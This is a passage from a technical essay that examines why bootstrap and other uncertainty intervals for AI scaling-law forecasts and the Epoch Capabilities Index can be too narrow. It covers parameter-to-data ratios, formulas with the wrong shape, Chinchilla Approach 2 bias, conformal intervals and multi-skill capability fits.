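The most direct remedy is to choose runs with clearly different ratios of tokens to parameters. If the lower ratio is 20, the approximate test of Kricheli and colleagues requires the upper ratio to be 13 to 20 times as high, depending on β. They recommend dividing the runs equally between the two ratios, spacing the model sizes evenly on a logarithmic scale, and calculating the exact condition number before training. In their example, ten model sizes from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, each at both 20 and 400 tokens per parameter, give a condition number of 21. Adding a third ratio in between can show that the formula has the wrong shape, though it makes A and B slightly harder to separate.

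Training a model on 400 tokens per parameter takes 20 times the compute of training the same model on 20. Using fewer tokens per parameter takes less compute, but the law may not hold at low ratios, as with the five runs that Besiroglu and colleagues dropped.

An analyst can also use the current fits to choose which run to train next. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with a few of the cheapest runs, then repeatedly adds the run expected to give the largest reduction in uncertainty about the target forecasts relative to its cost. Its measure of uncertainty has two parts: the spread of forecasts around each plausible fit, and the difference in forecasts between rival fits. A cheap run that adds little to the precision of any one fit can still be worth training if the rival fits predict different losses for it.

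In tests on 65 scaling laws from eight kinds of task, the method often came close to the accuracy of a fit to all the runs while using about 10% of the training budget. But a forecast can be accurate at the target even if its interval has poor coverage. The method begins with 2.5 runs per fitted parameter, so p/n starts at 0.4, where the bootstrap errors are large. It also uses earlier results to choose each new run, so the pairs bootstrap would treat deliberately chosen runs as a random sample. Anyone using the method would still need to check the intervals by simulating the whole selection procedure.

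If the ladder already exists and has only one ratio, it makes sense to fit fewer parameters. The reduced law has three, the combined coefficient, one exponent and the floor, and runs at three or more different model sizes can determine them all. With 20 runs, fitting three parameters instead of five also lowers p/n from 0.25 to 0.15, so the residual-bootstrap interval is about 8% too narrow instead of 13%. However, the reduced law can forecast only at the ladder's own ratio, and it ignores any small difference between the exponents.

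Any affordable ladder of training runs will leave some ambiguity, which a forecaster can report as a range. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) trains a neural network on simulated scaling curves to give a probability distribution for how a real curve will continue. Unlike an envelope, this method provides probabilities, but they depend on which curves the researchers considered plausible when they designed the simulation.

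A certified envelope needs no such assumption, and choosing its tolerance with the formula z²/(n − p) would give it an approximate confidence level. Mlodozeniec and Frei computed each end of the range in under a minute for the three-parameter law in the artificial example, but the calculation exceeded their compute budget for five-parameter laws at tight tolerances.

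## The second reply: the interval leaves out the largest errors

Suppose a laboratory has hundreds of runs for its five parameters, widely varied ratios of tokens to parameters, and an optimiser that converges on every refit. Its bootstrap interval then accurately describes how much the fitted curve would move if it trained the same ladder again. But the laboratory wants to know how far its next, much larger run will land from the forecast, and that distance can be much greater. Bryant and Liu make this argument in *Practical Scaling Laws*, where they use the bootstrap to show how stable their fits are but warn against using it as an error range for a new prediction. Adding runs narrows the bootstrap range but doesn't shrink some of the errors in the forecast.

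The bootstrap interval omits the new run's scatter around the curve, any error in the shape of the formula, and any change in training method between the small runs and the large one.

### The new run's own scatter

In the nine-run ladder from the first section, the excess loss scatters by 2% around a perfectly straight line. A correct 95% confidence interval for that line contains the result of a new run only 74% of the time at 10^22 operations and 87% of the time at 10^24. More runs lower this coverage, because the interval narrows around the line while individual runs scatter as much as before. With ten runs at each of the nine scales, the interval at 10^24 contains a new run only 48% of the time.

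Real scatter can be much larger than 2%. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues published a set of language-model runs that includes repeat runs for 18 settings. Bryant and Liu found that the repeats usually agreed closely, with a median spread of 0.027 in loss, but in three settings they differed by 0.17 to 0.36. For benchmark scores, *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes most of the width of its 95% prediction intervals to this kind of scatter and little to estimation error. Nearly all of those intervals contained the observed scores.

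Scatter is the easiest omission to fix because a prediction interval already allows for it, provided that the large run scatters about as much as the small ones did.

### A formula with the wrong shape

Now suppose the line bends slightly, so that the exponent in the nine-run ladder is 0.159 at 10^18 operations and falls by 0.0043 with every tenfold increase in compute, reaching 0.141 at 10^22. The runs still scatter by 2%, and the analyst still fits a straight line.

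| Target compute | 95% prediction interval from the straight line | How far the true curve lies above the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 (largest run) | ±5.6% | 1% |
| 10^24 | ±7.0% | 7% |
| 10^26 | ±8.9% | 19% |

The nine runs can barely reveal the bend, which is only 1.1 times the standard error with which they could measure it. Yet the nominal 95% interval misses about half of new runs at 10^24 and more than nine in ten at 10^26. Training more runs at the same scales would narrow the interval around the wrong line. (It would also make the bend easier to see in the residuals, but the analyst has to look for it.)

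Even when the formula is wrong, the pairs bootstrap can measure how the best-fitting straight line would vary from ladder to ladder. But that line describes the data within the ladder, and resampling can't show whether the true curve stays close to the line beyond it.

Bryant and Liu's own scaling law shows how much the formula matters on real data. They object that the five-parameter law predicts an infinite loss as the data shrink to nothing, cannot represent overfitting, and does not distinguish new data from repeated data. Their replacement is

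L(N, D, T) = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + cN^γ/D^δ

D counts unique training examples, and T counts all examples seen, including repeats. L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. It follows from the vocabulary size, so it needs no fitting. The terms in h represent too small a model, too little training, and overfitting. When h is small and every example is new, the law behaves much like the five-parameter one. The full law has eight fitted parameters: E, a, b, c and the four exponents.

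Bryant and Liu fitted this law and competing laws to the roughly 90% of runs in each of several data sets that used the least compute, then predicted the runs that used the most. The table gives the median held-out error over 200 bootstrap refits for each of five published sets of language-model runs.

| Law | Chinchilla | Muennighoff (repeated data) | Gadre (long training) | Porian | Farseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
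| Five-parameter law | 2.3% | 9.3% | 3.7% | 9.8% | 2.2% |
| Muennighoff and colleagues' law | 1.9% | 8.3% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Broken power law, two breaks | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| Farseer law | 1.5% | 9.8% | 3.7% | 8.4% | 0.7% |
| Bryant and Liu's law | 0.8% | 6.0% | 1.4% | 6.3% | 0.5% |

The fit within the ladder is a poor guide to these differences. When fitted to all the Chinchilla runs, the four laws in the table other than the broken power law have typical errors of 1.4% to 1.8%. On the held-out runs, their errors range from 0.8% to 2.3%.

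Resampling does little to reveal large forecast errors either. The Farseer data have 400 settings, so p/n for the five-parameter law is about 0.01. The law's typical error within the data is 0.9%, and stays at 0.9% across the middle 95% of refits, but its error on the held-out runs is more than twice that. The clearest case comes from small networks that Bryant and Liu trained to recognise handwritten digits, which overfit in a way the five-parameter law cannot represent. The law's held-out error in the logarithm of the loss was 0.331, roughly a factor of 1.4 in the loss itself, and 95% of refits put that error between 0.328 and 0.334.

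A richer formula can help, but it also raises p/n. The Gadre data contain only 35 runs, of which four are held out, so the eight-parameter law has a p/n of about 0.26. Its median error is 1.4%, but the bootstrap range runs from 0.5% to 9.1%. On the Chinchilla data, Bryant and Liu also ran a test that held out random fifths of the runs instead of the most expensive ones. Their law's error averaged 2.8% and reached 9.0% in the worst fifth, while the five-parameter law's error averaged 1.7%.

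Their law had the lowest median error in 16 of 18 tests, which include their own experiments and a second kind of holdout. They call those 16 wins statistically significant, but the claim is weaker than it sounds because the significance test treats 200 bootstrap refits of one data set as independent trials. Drawing more resamples would make the result look more significant without adding any evidence.

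### An error that every refit repeats

The method of analysis can introduce a similar error even when the formula is right. One example is Hoffmann and colleagues' comparison of models trained with equal compute, now known as Approach 2. Meta and DeepSeek have since used this method, which avoids the five-parameter fit:

1. Choose several compute budgets and train models of different sizes at each.
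2. At each budget, fit a parabola to loss against the logarithm of model size. The lowest point gives the best model size for that budget.
3. Fit a straight line through the logarithms of those best sizes against the logarithm of compute, and extend it.

Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, tested the method on artificial data with no noise. They computed losses from the five-parameter law for 15 model sizes at each of five budgets between 10^17 and 10^21 operations, then used Approach 2 to predict the best number of training tokens at 10^24 operations. The prediction was exact when α and β were equal and each set of sizes was centred on the true optimum, but it was wrong with the rounded exponents of the original Chinchilla fit, 0.34 and 0.28.

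The cause is that loss at a fixed budget does not follow a parabola. If α and β differ, the curve is steeper on one side of its minimum than on the other, so the lowest point of the best-fitting parabola is slightly to one side of the true minimum. This shift is the same at every budget, so the line fitted in the last step has the right slope but the wrong intercept.

Real experiments add another error because nobody knows the optimum in advance, so the model sizes tested may not be centred on it. The next table shows the error in the predicted number of tokens. It comes from Open Athena's *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, an earlier web version of the study. "Offset" means each set of runs centres on three times the optimal number of tokens, and "drift" means the centre moves from the optimum at the smallest budget to three times the optimum at the largest.

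| Exponents | Range sampled around the centre | Centred | Offset | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 and 0.28 | 1/4 to 4 times | −1.3% | +5.7% | +9.8% |
| 0.34 and 0.28 | 1/8 to 8 times | −2.9% | +3.4% | +6.9% |
| 0.465 and 0.155 | 1/4 to 4 times | −6.5% | +14.4% | +30.0% |
| 0.465 and 0.155 | 1/8 to 8 times | −13.9% | +7.0% | +23.0% |

Take the second row, with centred runs. The five estimated optima lie exactly on a straight line. A bootstrap that redraws those five points and refits the line would get the same line every time, and so an interval of zero width around an answer that is 2.9% too low. With noisy data the interval would have some width, but its centre would still be wrong. (Approach 2 can suffer from a high p/n as well, since a two-parameter line through five optima has a p/n of 0.4.)

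Using runs recovered from Meta's Llama 3 report, Czech and colleagues found that Approach 2 recommended about 60% more tokens than a direct fit of the five-parameter law. They estimated that following Approach 2 at the budget of the largest Llama 3 model, 3.8 × 10^25 operations, would waste 6.5% of the compute, or $1.4 million, with a 90% bootstrap range of $412,000 to $2.9 million. They treated the direct fit as correct, so this estimate also depends on a formula. Most of the gap disappeared when they removed off-centre budgets and those with nearly flat loss curves, which suggests that the gap came from the method rather than chance.

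### A change of training method

A scaling law's constants also depend on how the laboratory trained the runs. Bryant and Liu list the architecture, the training data, the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule, the batch size and how researchers chose these settings. Any of these can change the fitted values, so they advise holding all of them fixed across the ladder and refitting when one changes. Zhao and Ren warn that a change in optimisation or data can alter the curve itself.

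Holding the method fixed makes the ladder easier to fit, but the runs then contain no information about how a different method would perform. If every small run uses one optimiser and the large run uses another, resampling the small runs cannot capture the effect of the switch. A better method makes the forecast too pessimistic, and a method that works badly at scale makes it too optimistic.

Results in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) suggest how large this error can be for benchmark accuracy. The researchers fitted two formulas that predict accuracy from loss, a logistic curve and a broken power law, to runs from the DataDecide suite. They then applied the fitted formulas to Pythia and OLMo-Hybrid, model families with different training data, sizes and architectures. The error was about four times as large as on new random seeds of the original models, even though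 the researchers supplied the true loss at every point. Several things changed at once, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of any one change, but a bootstrap over the original runs would not have included any of them.

### Conformal intervals and what they assume

Conformal prediction builds an interval from a model's errors on data held out of the fit. Suppose an analyst has 19 held-out runs and records how far each lands from the forecast. If a new run's error is equally likely to take any rank among the 20 errors, it has an 18 in 20 chance of being no larger than the 18th smallest recorded error. An interval that extends that far on each side of the forecast therefore covers the new run at least 90% of the time. This holds whether or not the formula is right and whatever the distribution of the errors. Because the recorded errors come from actual runs, they include both scatter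 and the effects of a formula with the wrong shape.

*Conformalized Scaling Laws*, by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, compares conformal intervals with ordinary least-squares intervals on simulated data resembling the Pythia models. At scales beyond the fitted range, nominal 95% least-squares intervals had 61% coverage. Conformal intervals with a 90% target had 89.7% coverage.

The 61% is harder to interpret because their results describe coverage as "joint". If that means the intervals must contain the results at several scales at once, some shortfall from 95% is normal, since ten independent 95% intervals all contain their results only about 60% of the time. They also call the least-squares ranges confidence intervals. If those ranges leave out the scatter of new runs, they will miss too many runs even when the formula is right.

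Distance alone cannot explain the shortfall. If the formula is right and the noise is Gaussian, independent and equally large everywhere, a 95% least-squares prediction interval contains a new run exactly 95% of the time at any distance. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi claim that least-squares intervals contain new runs too rarely once the extrapolation distance exceeds the size of the residuals. That cannot be true in general unless the formula is wrong, the noise breaks those assumptions, or the interval is of a different kind.

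Their claim that the conformal guarantee needs no distributional assumptions is true only of the shape of the errors. The guarantee still requires the new run and the held-out runs to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of their errors is equally likely. A run a hundred times larger than any other is not exchangeable with the rest, because forecast errors tend to grow with distance from the fitted runs. The guarantee would hold if the held-out runs were as large as the new one, but a developer who could afford those runs would have little need for the forecast. The method achieved its 89.7% in one simulation, where the researchers chose how the curve continued.

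A larger test shows what can happen when exchangeability fails. Cham, Tama and Wang (2026), in *Know When the Equation Is Wrong*, studied software that searches for equations to fit scientific data, on 109 problems such as chemical reactions and oscillators. Their conformal intervals, aimed at 90%, covered about 90% of new points inside the range of the data. Outside it, coverage fell to between 37% and 67%, depending on the search method. Each problem supplied 3,200 points for fitting, and the equations from their own system had about seven or eight coefficients, so p/n was below 0.003. Too many parameters for the data cannot explain that failure. (The problems are not scaling laws, so the size of the drop may not carry over.)

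Cham and colleagues then kept up to 24 candidate equations for each problem and widened the interval wherever their predictions differed. Coverage outside the range rose to between 76% and 96%. A forecaster could do the same with rival scaling laws, but the method helps only if the candidates differ in the assumption that is in doubt. For example, if every candidate levels off at a fixed floor, their similar predictions are not evidence that the floor exists.

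Bryant and Liu try to make the held-out errors resemble the errors of a real extrapolation:

1. Sort the runs along the axis of extrapolation, such as compute, and fit the law to the lowest 40%.
2. Predict every run above that cut and record each error in the logarithm of the loss.
3. Move the cut up by 5% of the runs and repeat, stopping after 85%.
4. Pool the errors and take the range that leaves out 5% at each end. Applied to a new forecast, this gives a 90% interval, which can be longer on one side than on the other.

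This is much closer to the actual task than holding out runs at random. If a law consistently predicts too high a loss for larger models, it will do so in these tests too, and the interval will shift down to compensate. The intervals were wider on a grid of small language models trained on children's stories, where every law tested was inaccurate, than on the Chinchilla data.

But pooling errors does not restore the guarantee. With 100 runs, the procedure gives 375 errors from only 60 distinct runs, and 40% of the errors come from the 15 largest runs. Most of the errors also come from short extrapolations. If the 100 runs are evenly spaced over four powers of ten in compute, only about 4% of the errors come from forecasts for runs at least a hundred times larger than any in the fit. An interval for a run a hundred times larger than any in the ladder would therefore rest mainly on much easier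 forecasts. The early fits partly offset this because they use fewer runs than the final fit and so tend to make larger errors.

Developers with short ladders cannot use the method. A conformal interval needs at least nine held-out errors for 90% coverage and 19 for 95%, and Bryant and Liu's two-sided version needs 19 for 90%. A developer with seven runs cannot get that many held-out errors without reusing the same runs many times.

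### Ranges learned from other training runs

Another option is to learn the size of forecast errors from many earlier runs. Hu and colleagues trained a neural network on 144 runs, each with accuracy curves for 66 tasks. Given the first 20% of a new run, the network predicts a range for the rest, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, which should contain 80% of outcomes. The ranges contained 77.6% of outcomes, and those from a version that saw past accuracies but no losses contained 74.6%.

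Those figures are close to the target because the network was trained on how real runs continued, so its ranges can include both scatter and irregular curve shapes. But its task is easier than forecasting a model from a ladder of smaller models, because the network is given a fifth of the run it is predicting. The percentages are also averages, and coverage could be lower on unfamiliar model families. The network's ranges can include a change of method only if similar changes occurred in the runs it was trained on.

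### What a defender of the bootstrap can say

The bootstrap interval is still useful. A defender can present it as the uncertainty in the forecast if the formula is right and the large run uses the same method as the small ones. Read that way, it can help researchers judge, for example, whether more runs of the same kind would improve the fit. It can also be enough on its own for some decisions. If the range is already too wide to choose between two model sizes, adding the missing errors will not make the choice clearer.

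The label has to state what the interval leaves out, as *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026) does. The paper fits several laws to image models trained on smaller budgets, measures the laws' errors at larger budgets, and bootstraps the held-out results 10,000 times while keeping the fitted laws fixed. It states that the intervals show only how sensitive the measured error is to the choice of held-out runs, and exclude uncertainty from training seeds and from fitting the laws.

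The defender's best answer is to test the interval on larger runs held out of the fit. Zhao and Ren recommend this, along with repeated seeds and a check for trends in the residuals. Some papers already run a version of this test. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) fits a law for groups of models that pool their predictions, then tests it on settings where the fit had seen only single models. The held-out runs should lie beyond the range of the fitted ones. On the Farseer data, the five-parameter law's error was 0.9% when Bryant and Liu held out runs at random, but 2.2% when they held out the most expensive ones.

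A few successes prove little about coverage. If an interval's true coverage is 61% instead of 95%, five independent tests will all succeed about 8% of the time. Held-out runs from one ladder are not independent tests, because they share one fitted curve and tend to miss it in the same direction. Measuring coverage properly takes many ladders, each with its own large runs.

These tests are also limited by how far they extrapolate. Bryant and Liu's furthest test on published language models used seven runs with 1.7 to 5.4 times the compute of the largest run in the fit, but a developer may want to forecast at a hundred times the compute of the ladder's largest run. In the bent nine-run ladder, an analyst could hold out the two largest runs, fit a line to the other seven, and predict the run at 10^22. The bend would make that forecast wrong by less than 3%, which is inside the 95% prediction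 interval of ±7.3%. The straight line would usually pass the test, even though its forecast for 10^26 would be wrong by about 19%.

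## Capability scores built from many fitted parameters

Most of the scaling laws discussed so far have fewer than ten fitted parameters, so a laboratory can lower p/n by training more runs. This is often not possible for forecasts of general capability, because they start from an estimated capability score for each AI model, and every new model adds a parameter. The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that the research organisation Epoch AI estimates from many models' scores on many benchmarks (standard tests).

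### One scale from many tests

A single benchmark can't track progress for long. As Epoch AI explains, two weak models can both score 0% and two strong ones can both score 100%, even if one of each pair is much better than the other. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 38 benchmarks using the formula

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and is unrelated to the noise variance σ² in earlier sections. C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope sets how fast the score changes around that point.

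On Epoch AI's current scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. Epoch's *Methodology* gives two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Raising a model's score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on the first benchmark and 13 on the second.

Benchmark scores alone do not determine the scale on which capability and difficulty are measured. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving every slope. Ho and colleagues set the scale by fixing the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, at 0 and its slope at 1. They fitted the other parameters by least squares, with a mild penalty on large values.

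### Counting the parameters

The fit covers 179 models and 38 benchmarks, with a capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark. Two of these 255 values are fixed, which leaves 253 free parameters. The data are 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the 6,802 that would exist if every model had been tested on every benchmark. The ratio of parameters to data points, p/n, is therefore 253/1,324, or 0.19, roughly nine times the ratio for the Chinchilla data.

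Under the linear formula, a residual-bootstrap interval at that ratio is about 10% too narrow, so a nominal 95% interval covers the true value about 92% of the time. The penalty should reduce the error slightly because it keeps the parameters from fitting the noise as closely.

Models vary a lot around this average. The fit has one parameter for each model and two for each benchmark. If a model has k scores and a benchmark has j, the fit adapts to the model's score on that benchmark by roughly 1/k + 2/j. Summed over the whole table, this gives 255, which is p before fixing the two values. Ho and colleagues dropped models with three or fewer scores, so k is at least 4, and it averages 7.4. The average benchmark has 35 scores.

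| Scores for the model | Local ratio, benchmark with 35 scores | Local ratio, benchmark with 10 scores |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

New models on new benchmarks tend to have the fewest scores, and they are also the ones that forecasters care about most.

Even these ratios are optimistic when a model's scores are close to 0% or 100%, where the S-curve is flat. In a least-squares fit, the information a score provides about capability is proportional to the square of the curve's steepness at that score. A score of 95% provides about 1/28 as much information as a score of 50% on the same benchmark, so a model with one score of 50% and three of 95% has the equivalent of about 1.1 scores of 50%.

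The published fit statistics suggest that the residuals are too small. Ho and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.0098, apparently on scores held out in cross-validation, which means a typical miss of 10 percentage points. They also report the Akaike information criterion, which rewards close fit and penalises extra parameters. If they used the usual least-squares formula for it, the mean squared residual on the fitted scores was about 0.0051. The held-out errors would then have nearly twice the variance of the residuals. The linear formulas for normal inputs give a factor of about 1.5, and uneven numbers of scores per model could explain why the factor here is larger.

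### Why more models do not help

If Epoch keeps the same 38 benchmarks and adds models averaging 7.4 scores each, the benchmark parameters become a smaller share of the total, but each new model still adds one parameter. Doubling the number of models lowers p/n from 0.19 to 0.16, and multiplying it by ten lowers p/n to 0.14. The ratio cannot fall below 1/7.4, or 0.135. El Karoui and Purdom's theory assumes this kind of growth, which was hypothetical for a scaling law but is how this index's data set actually grows.

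More scores per model would help. If all 179 models had scores on all 38 benchmarks, p/n would be 0.04. But the missing scores are often the least informative, because old models would score near zero on new benchmarks and new models would score near 100% on old ones.

The count of 1,324 also overstates the number of independent observations. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding information. They also find that models from the same developer deviate from the fitted curve in similar ways. Several of Anthropic's Claude models score higher than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. If a Claude model's four scores all came from coding benchmarks, most of them would be off in the same direction, and the fit would overestimate the model's capability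 and understate the uncertainty.

### Which linear results carry over

If the slopes were known, the formula would be nearly linear in the middle of the S-curve, and each score would depend on one capability minus one difficulty. But the fit also estimates the slopes, which multiply the capabilities, so it is not linear overall. A linear approximation still holds near the best fit, and the residuals of an unpenalised fit lose a share of their variance close to p/n, so that part of the theory should carry over reasonably well.

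At a p/n of 0.19, the pairs bootstrap should overestimate the variance by about 11%, according to a result that assumes normally distributed inputs. That result is only suggestive here, because the inputs mostly record which model was tested on which benchmark, and the leverages are very uneven.

Nonlinearity can also bias the estimates. Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott showed in 1948 that when each new subject adds its own parameter but only a few observations, estimates of the shared parameters can converge to the wrong values no matter how many subjects there are. In this index, the shared parameters are the difficulties and slopes. A bootstrap refits the same formula to the same kind of data, so its intervals can be centred on the wrong values.

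Small changes in scores can shift the shared parameters a lot on new benchmarks. Suppose two models with capabilities of 140 and 150 score 2% and 5% on a hard benchmark. The curve through those two points gives the benchmark a difficulty of 181. If the weaker model had scored 1%, the difficulty would be 168. Ho and colleagues think their fit probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because most of the scores on them also lie on the flat part of the curve.

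### Scores, benchmarks or models?

An analyst who wants to bootstrap this index has to choose what to redraw, and each choice measures something different.

Redrawing individual scores is closest to the ordinary pairs bootstrap. It measures how much a model's estimated capability depends on the particular results in the table. For a model with only four scores, about 14% of resamples contain just one of them or none. The model's capability is then estimated from a single benchmark or, with no scores, from the penalty alone. These refits are common enough to set both ends of a 95% interval.

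Redrawing whole benchmarks estimates how the index would change if Epoch had collected different tests. This often matters more, because a benchmark that suits one developer's models shifts all of them together. But there are only 38 benchmarks, and a model with four scores loses most of them just as often. About 36% of resamples would also leave out WinoGrande, so the analyst would have to fix the scale another way.

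Resampling whole models works well for the benchmark difficulties and slopes but badly for the capabilities. A model left out of a resample gets no capability estimate in that refit, and a model that is drawn always has the same scores. Its estimate changes only because the benchmark parameters change, so the interval doesn't account for noise in the model's own scores.

Ho and colleagues used none of these for their error bars. They moved one model's capability away from its best-fitting value until the fitting loss rose by 5%. If the loss covers all 1,324 scores and the other parameters are held fixed, the conversion used earlier for envelopes of good fits, z²/(n − p), puts the ends of the bar roughly 7.3 standard errors from the estimate. A 95% interval would extend only about 2 standard errors either way.

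The width of such a bar has no fixed meaning, because it depends on how many other models are in the table. If Epoch doubled the size of the table by adding unrelated models, the total loss would roughly double, and so would the 5% allowance. Every existing model's bar would get about 40% wider, even though the evidence about that model had not changed.

In one check that resembles a bootstrap over benchmarks, the team dropped a random share of the benchmarks 100 times and refitted each time. The estimated yearly rate of improvement varied between 0.43 and 0.64 units, around a central estimate of 0.55. Because they dropped benchmarks without replacement, this range depends on how many they dropped. In other checks, changing the benchmark that fixes the scale made little difference, while accepting models with fewer scores produced more outliers.

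### Epoch's Bayesian version

Epoch AI has since replaced least squares with a Bayesian fit. This starts from a prior, the distribution of plausible values for each parameter before the scores are considered, and updates it with the scores to get a posterior. Epoch AI reports the average of each model's posterior as its ECI and the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile as a 90% credible interval.

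The S-curve is the same, but each benchmark now has its own noise level, and the noise shrinks as the expected score approaches 0% or 100%. A score of 95% now carries roughly a fifth as much information as a score of 50%, up from 1/28. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, which excludes models whose scores are nearly all on the flat parts of the curve.

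Capability and difficulty have flat priors, which treat every value within wide limits as equally plausible. These priors don't pull a model with few scores towards the average, so its interval gets wider. The slopes and noise levels have hierarchical priors, so the fit uses all the benchmarks to estimate a typical value and how much the values vary. A benchmark with few scores then gets a slope close to the typical one unless its scores clearly disagree. In the example with scores of 2% and 5%, this would stop a difference of one percentage point from moving the difficulty so far.

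The priors reduce the effective number of benchmark parameters, but each model still has its own capability parameter. The main gain is that a Bayesian fit forms its intervals by averaging over all the combinations of capability, difficulty, slope and noise that are consistent with the scores, rather than by redrawing residuals that the fit has already shrunk. In a linear model with Gaussian noise, flat priors on the coefficients and the standard flat prior on the logarithm of the noise level give exactly the classical t intervals, which have correct coverage at any p/n below 1 if the model is right. The ECI is nonlinear and has different noise priors, so this result is only suggestive here, but it is a good reason to prefer the Bayesian fit to a simple bootstrap.

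A Bayesian fit can also fail numerically. Epoch notes that capability, difficulty and slope are strongly correlated, which slows sampling from the posterior. Its software runs a short pilot to learn the correlations, uses them in the main run, and repeats that run with more draws if it fails any of three convergence tests. This guards against the kind of early stopping that spoiled the Chinchilla interval.

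Overlapping intervals at the top of Epoch's index are weak evidence that two models are tied. The two models that fix the scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, have no uncertainty by construction, so any error in their scores passes to the other models' scores. Suppose all models have independent errors of equal size before the scale is fixed. Afterward, a model at 140, halfway between the two, has 1.2 times its original error. A model at 170 has 2.4 times its original error, because extrapolation magnifies any error in the distance between the two reference models. Two models near 170 share most of that extra error, and the shared part cancels when one compares them. The error in their difference is only 1.4 times one model's original error, whereas combining their separate intervals as if their errors were independent would give 3.5 times.

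### More than one skill

The intervals are also calculated on the assumption that one number describes a model's capability. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Greg Burnham, who found that two components explain most of the variation in largely the same data. The first is close to general capability, and the second separates models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics from models with the opposite profile.

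A multi-skill version of the index would give each model one ability per skill, and each benchmark a difficulty plus one weight per skill. With K skills, K² + K of these values are redundant and must be fixed. For the 179 models and 38 benchmarks in Ho and colleagues' table, that would leave 179K + 38(K + 1) − K(K + 1) parameters to estimate.

| Skills | Free parameters | p/n | Scores per ability for a model with four scores |
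|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 253 | 0.19 | 4 |
| 2 | 466 | 0.35 | 2 |
| 3 | 677 | 0.51 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 886 | 0.67 | 1 |

With four skills, p/n is above 0.63, the limit at which the pairs bootstrap breaks down completely unless a penalty or a prior constrains the refits. The single index keeps p/n low enough to avoid this by treating a model's particular strengths and weaknesses as noise, but a specialised model's capability score then depends on which benchmarks it was tested on.

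Priors can make a four-skill fit possible, but they also partly determine the result. A Bayesian version fitted in 2026 used a larger table with only about 6% of its cells filled. Repeated runs produced different sets of skills until the modellers added assumptions, such as that each new release in a model family tends to improve on the last. Even then, some runs placed a number of older models differently.

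*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, first posted in December 2025, fits a scaling law whose number of parameters does not grow as model families are added. It covers 285 open models from 170 families on 12 benchmarks. Each model has four skills: mathematics, instruction following, common-sense reasoning and logical reasoning. These depend on the model's size, its training tokens and a set of abilities shared by its family. Estimating the family abilities as ordinary parameters would take 4 × 170 = 680 parameters. The paper instead treats them as random draws from a normal distribution and averages over that distribution, which leaves 78 parameters.

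To test the forecasts, the researchers held out six models, five of them with 34 to 72 billion parameters, and kept smaller models from the same families in the fit. This gave 72 held-out scores. If the 95% intervals were exactly right, about four scores should fall outside them, which is consistent with the earlier finding that nearly all fell inside. But six models from a handful of families are too few to measure coverage precisely.

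The researchers traced most of the intervals' width to scatter, as noted earlier, by fixing every parameter and family ability at its average and redrawing only the scores. The small share of estimation error limits the damage that a high p/n could do. If estimation error makes up a tenth of the variance and a faulty method halves it, the prediction interval narrows by less than 3%. The same reasoning gives no comfort about the ECI, where the target is the capability itself and the interval consists entirely of estimation error. (The scatter is not pure chance, either. It includes anything about a model that four skills fail to capture.)

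The paper's simulations show that prediction intervals can look good while some parameter intervals are poor. For the effects of model size and training data, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value between 91% and 100% of the time. For one benchmark's intercept, which sets how easy the benchmark is, coverage was 90% with 100 families, 73% with 150 and 53% with 200. A high p/n can't explain this drop, because p/n falls as families are added. The drop looks more like the effect of a bias that matters more as the intervals shrink. The researchers suggest that computational difficulty may be responsible.

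The choice of four skills was partly a judgement. The Akaike criterion was lowest with six, but three of the six were highly correlated and the improvement over four was small. The researchers also measured the average error on the held-out models with different numbers of skills, this time leaving the models' whole families out of the fit:

| Skills | All 12 benchmarks | Instruction following (IFEval) | Logic puzzles (BBH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
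|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.9 points | 18.3 | 9.2 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 7.2 | 14.1 | 7.3 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 11.4 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 8.8 | 10.2 | 15.3 | 11.9 |

The overall error hardly changes between two and four skills, given standard errors of about 0.7 points, but the errors on individual benchmarks change a lot. Adding a fourth skill improves the forecasts for instruction following and worsens them for logic puzzles. A simpler baseline using only training compute and a separate starting level for each family had a lower overall error than any of the four versions, at 4.8 points. An interval computed with the number of skills fixed at four leaves out all of this variation. A forecaster could include it by fitting several versions and reporting the range of their predictions, as Cham and colleagues did with rival equations.

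## Trend forecasts through few models, and how they fared

Many forecasts of AI progress extend a trend line instead of using a scaling law or an index with hundreds of parameters. The forecaster plots one number for each leading model against its release date and draws a line through the points. The line has only two parameters, but it is often fitted to fewer than twenty models. It also has no input for compute, data or training method, so it continues at the same rate whatever the laboratories change. Several of these forecasts are now old enough to compare with what happened.

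### METR's two stages

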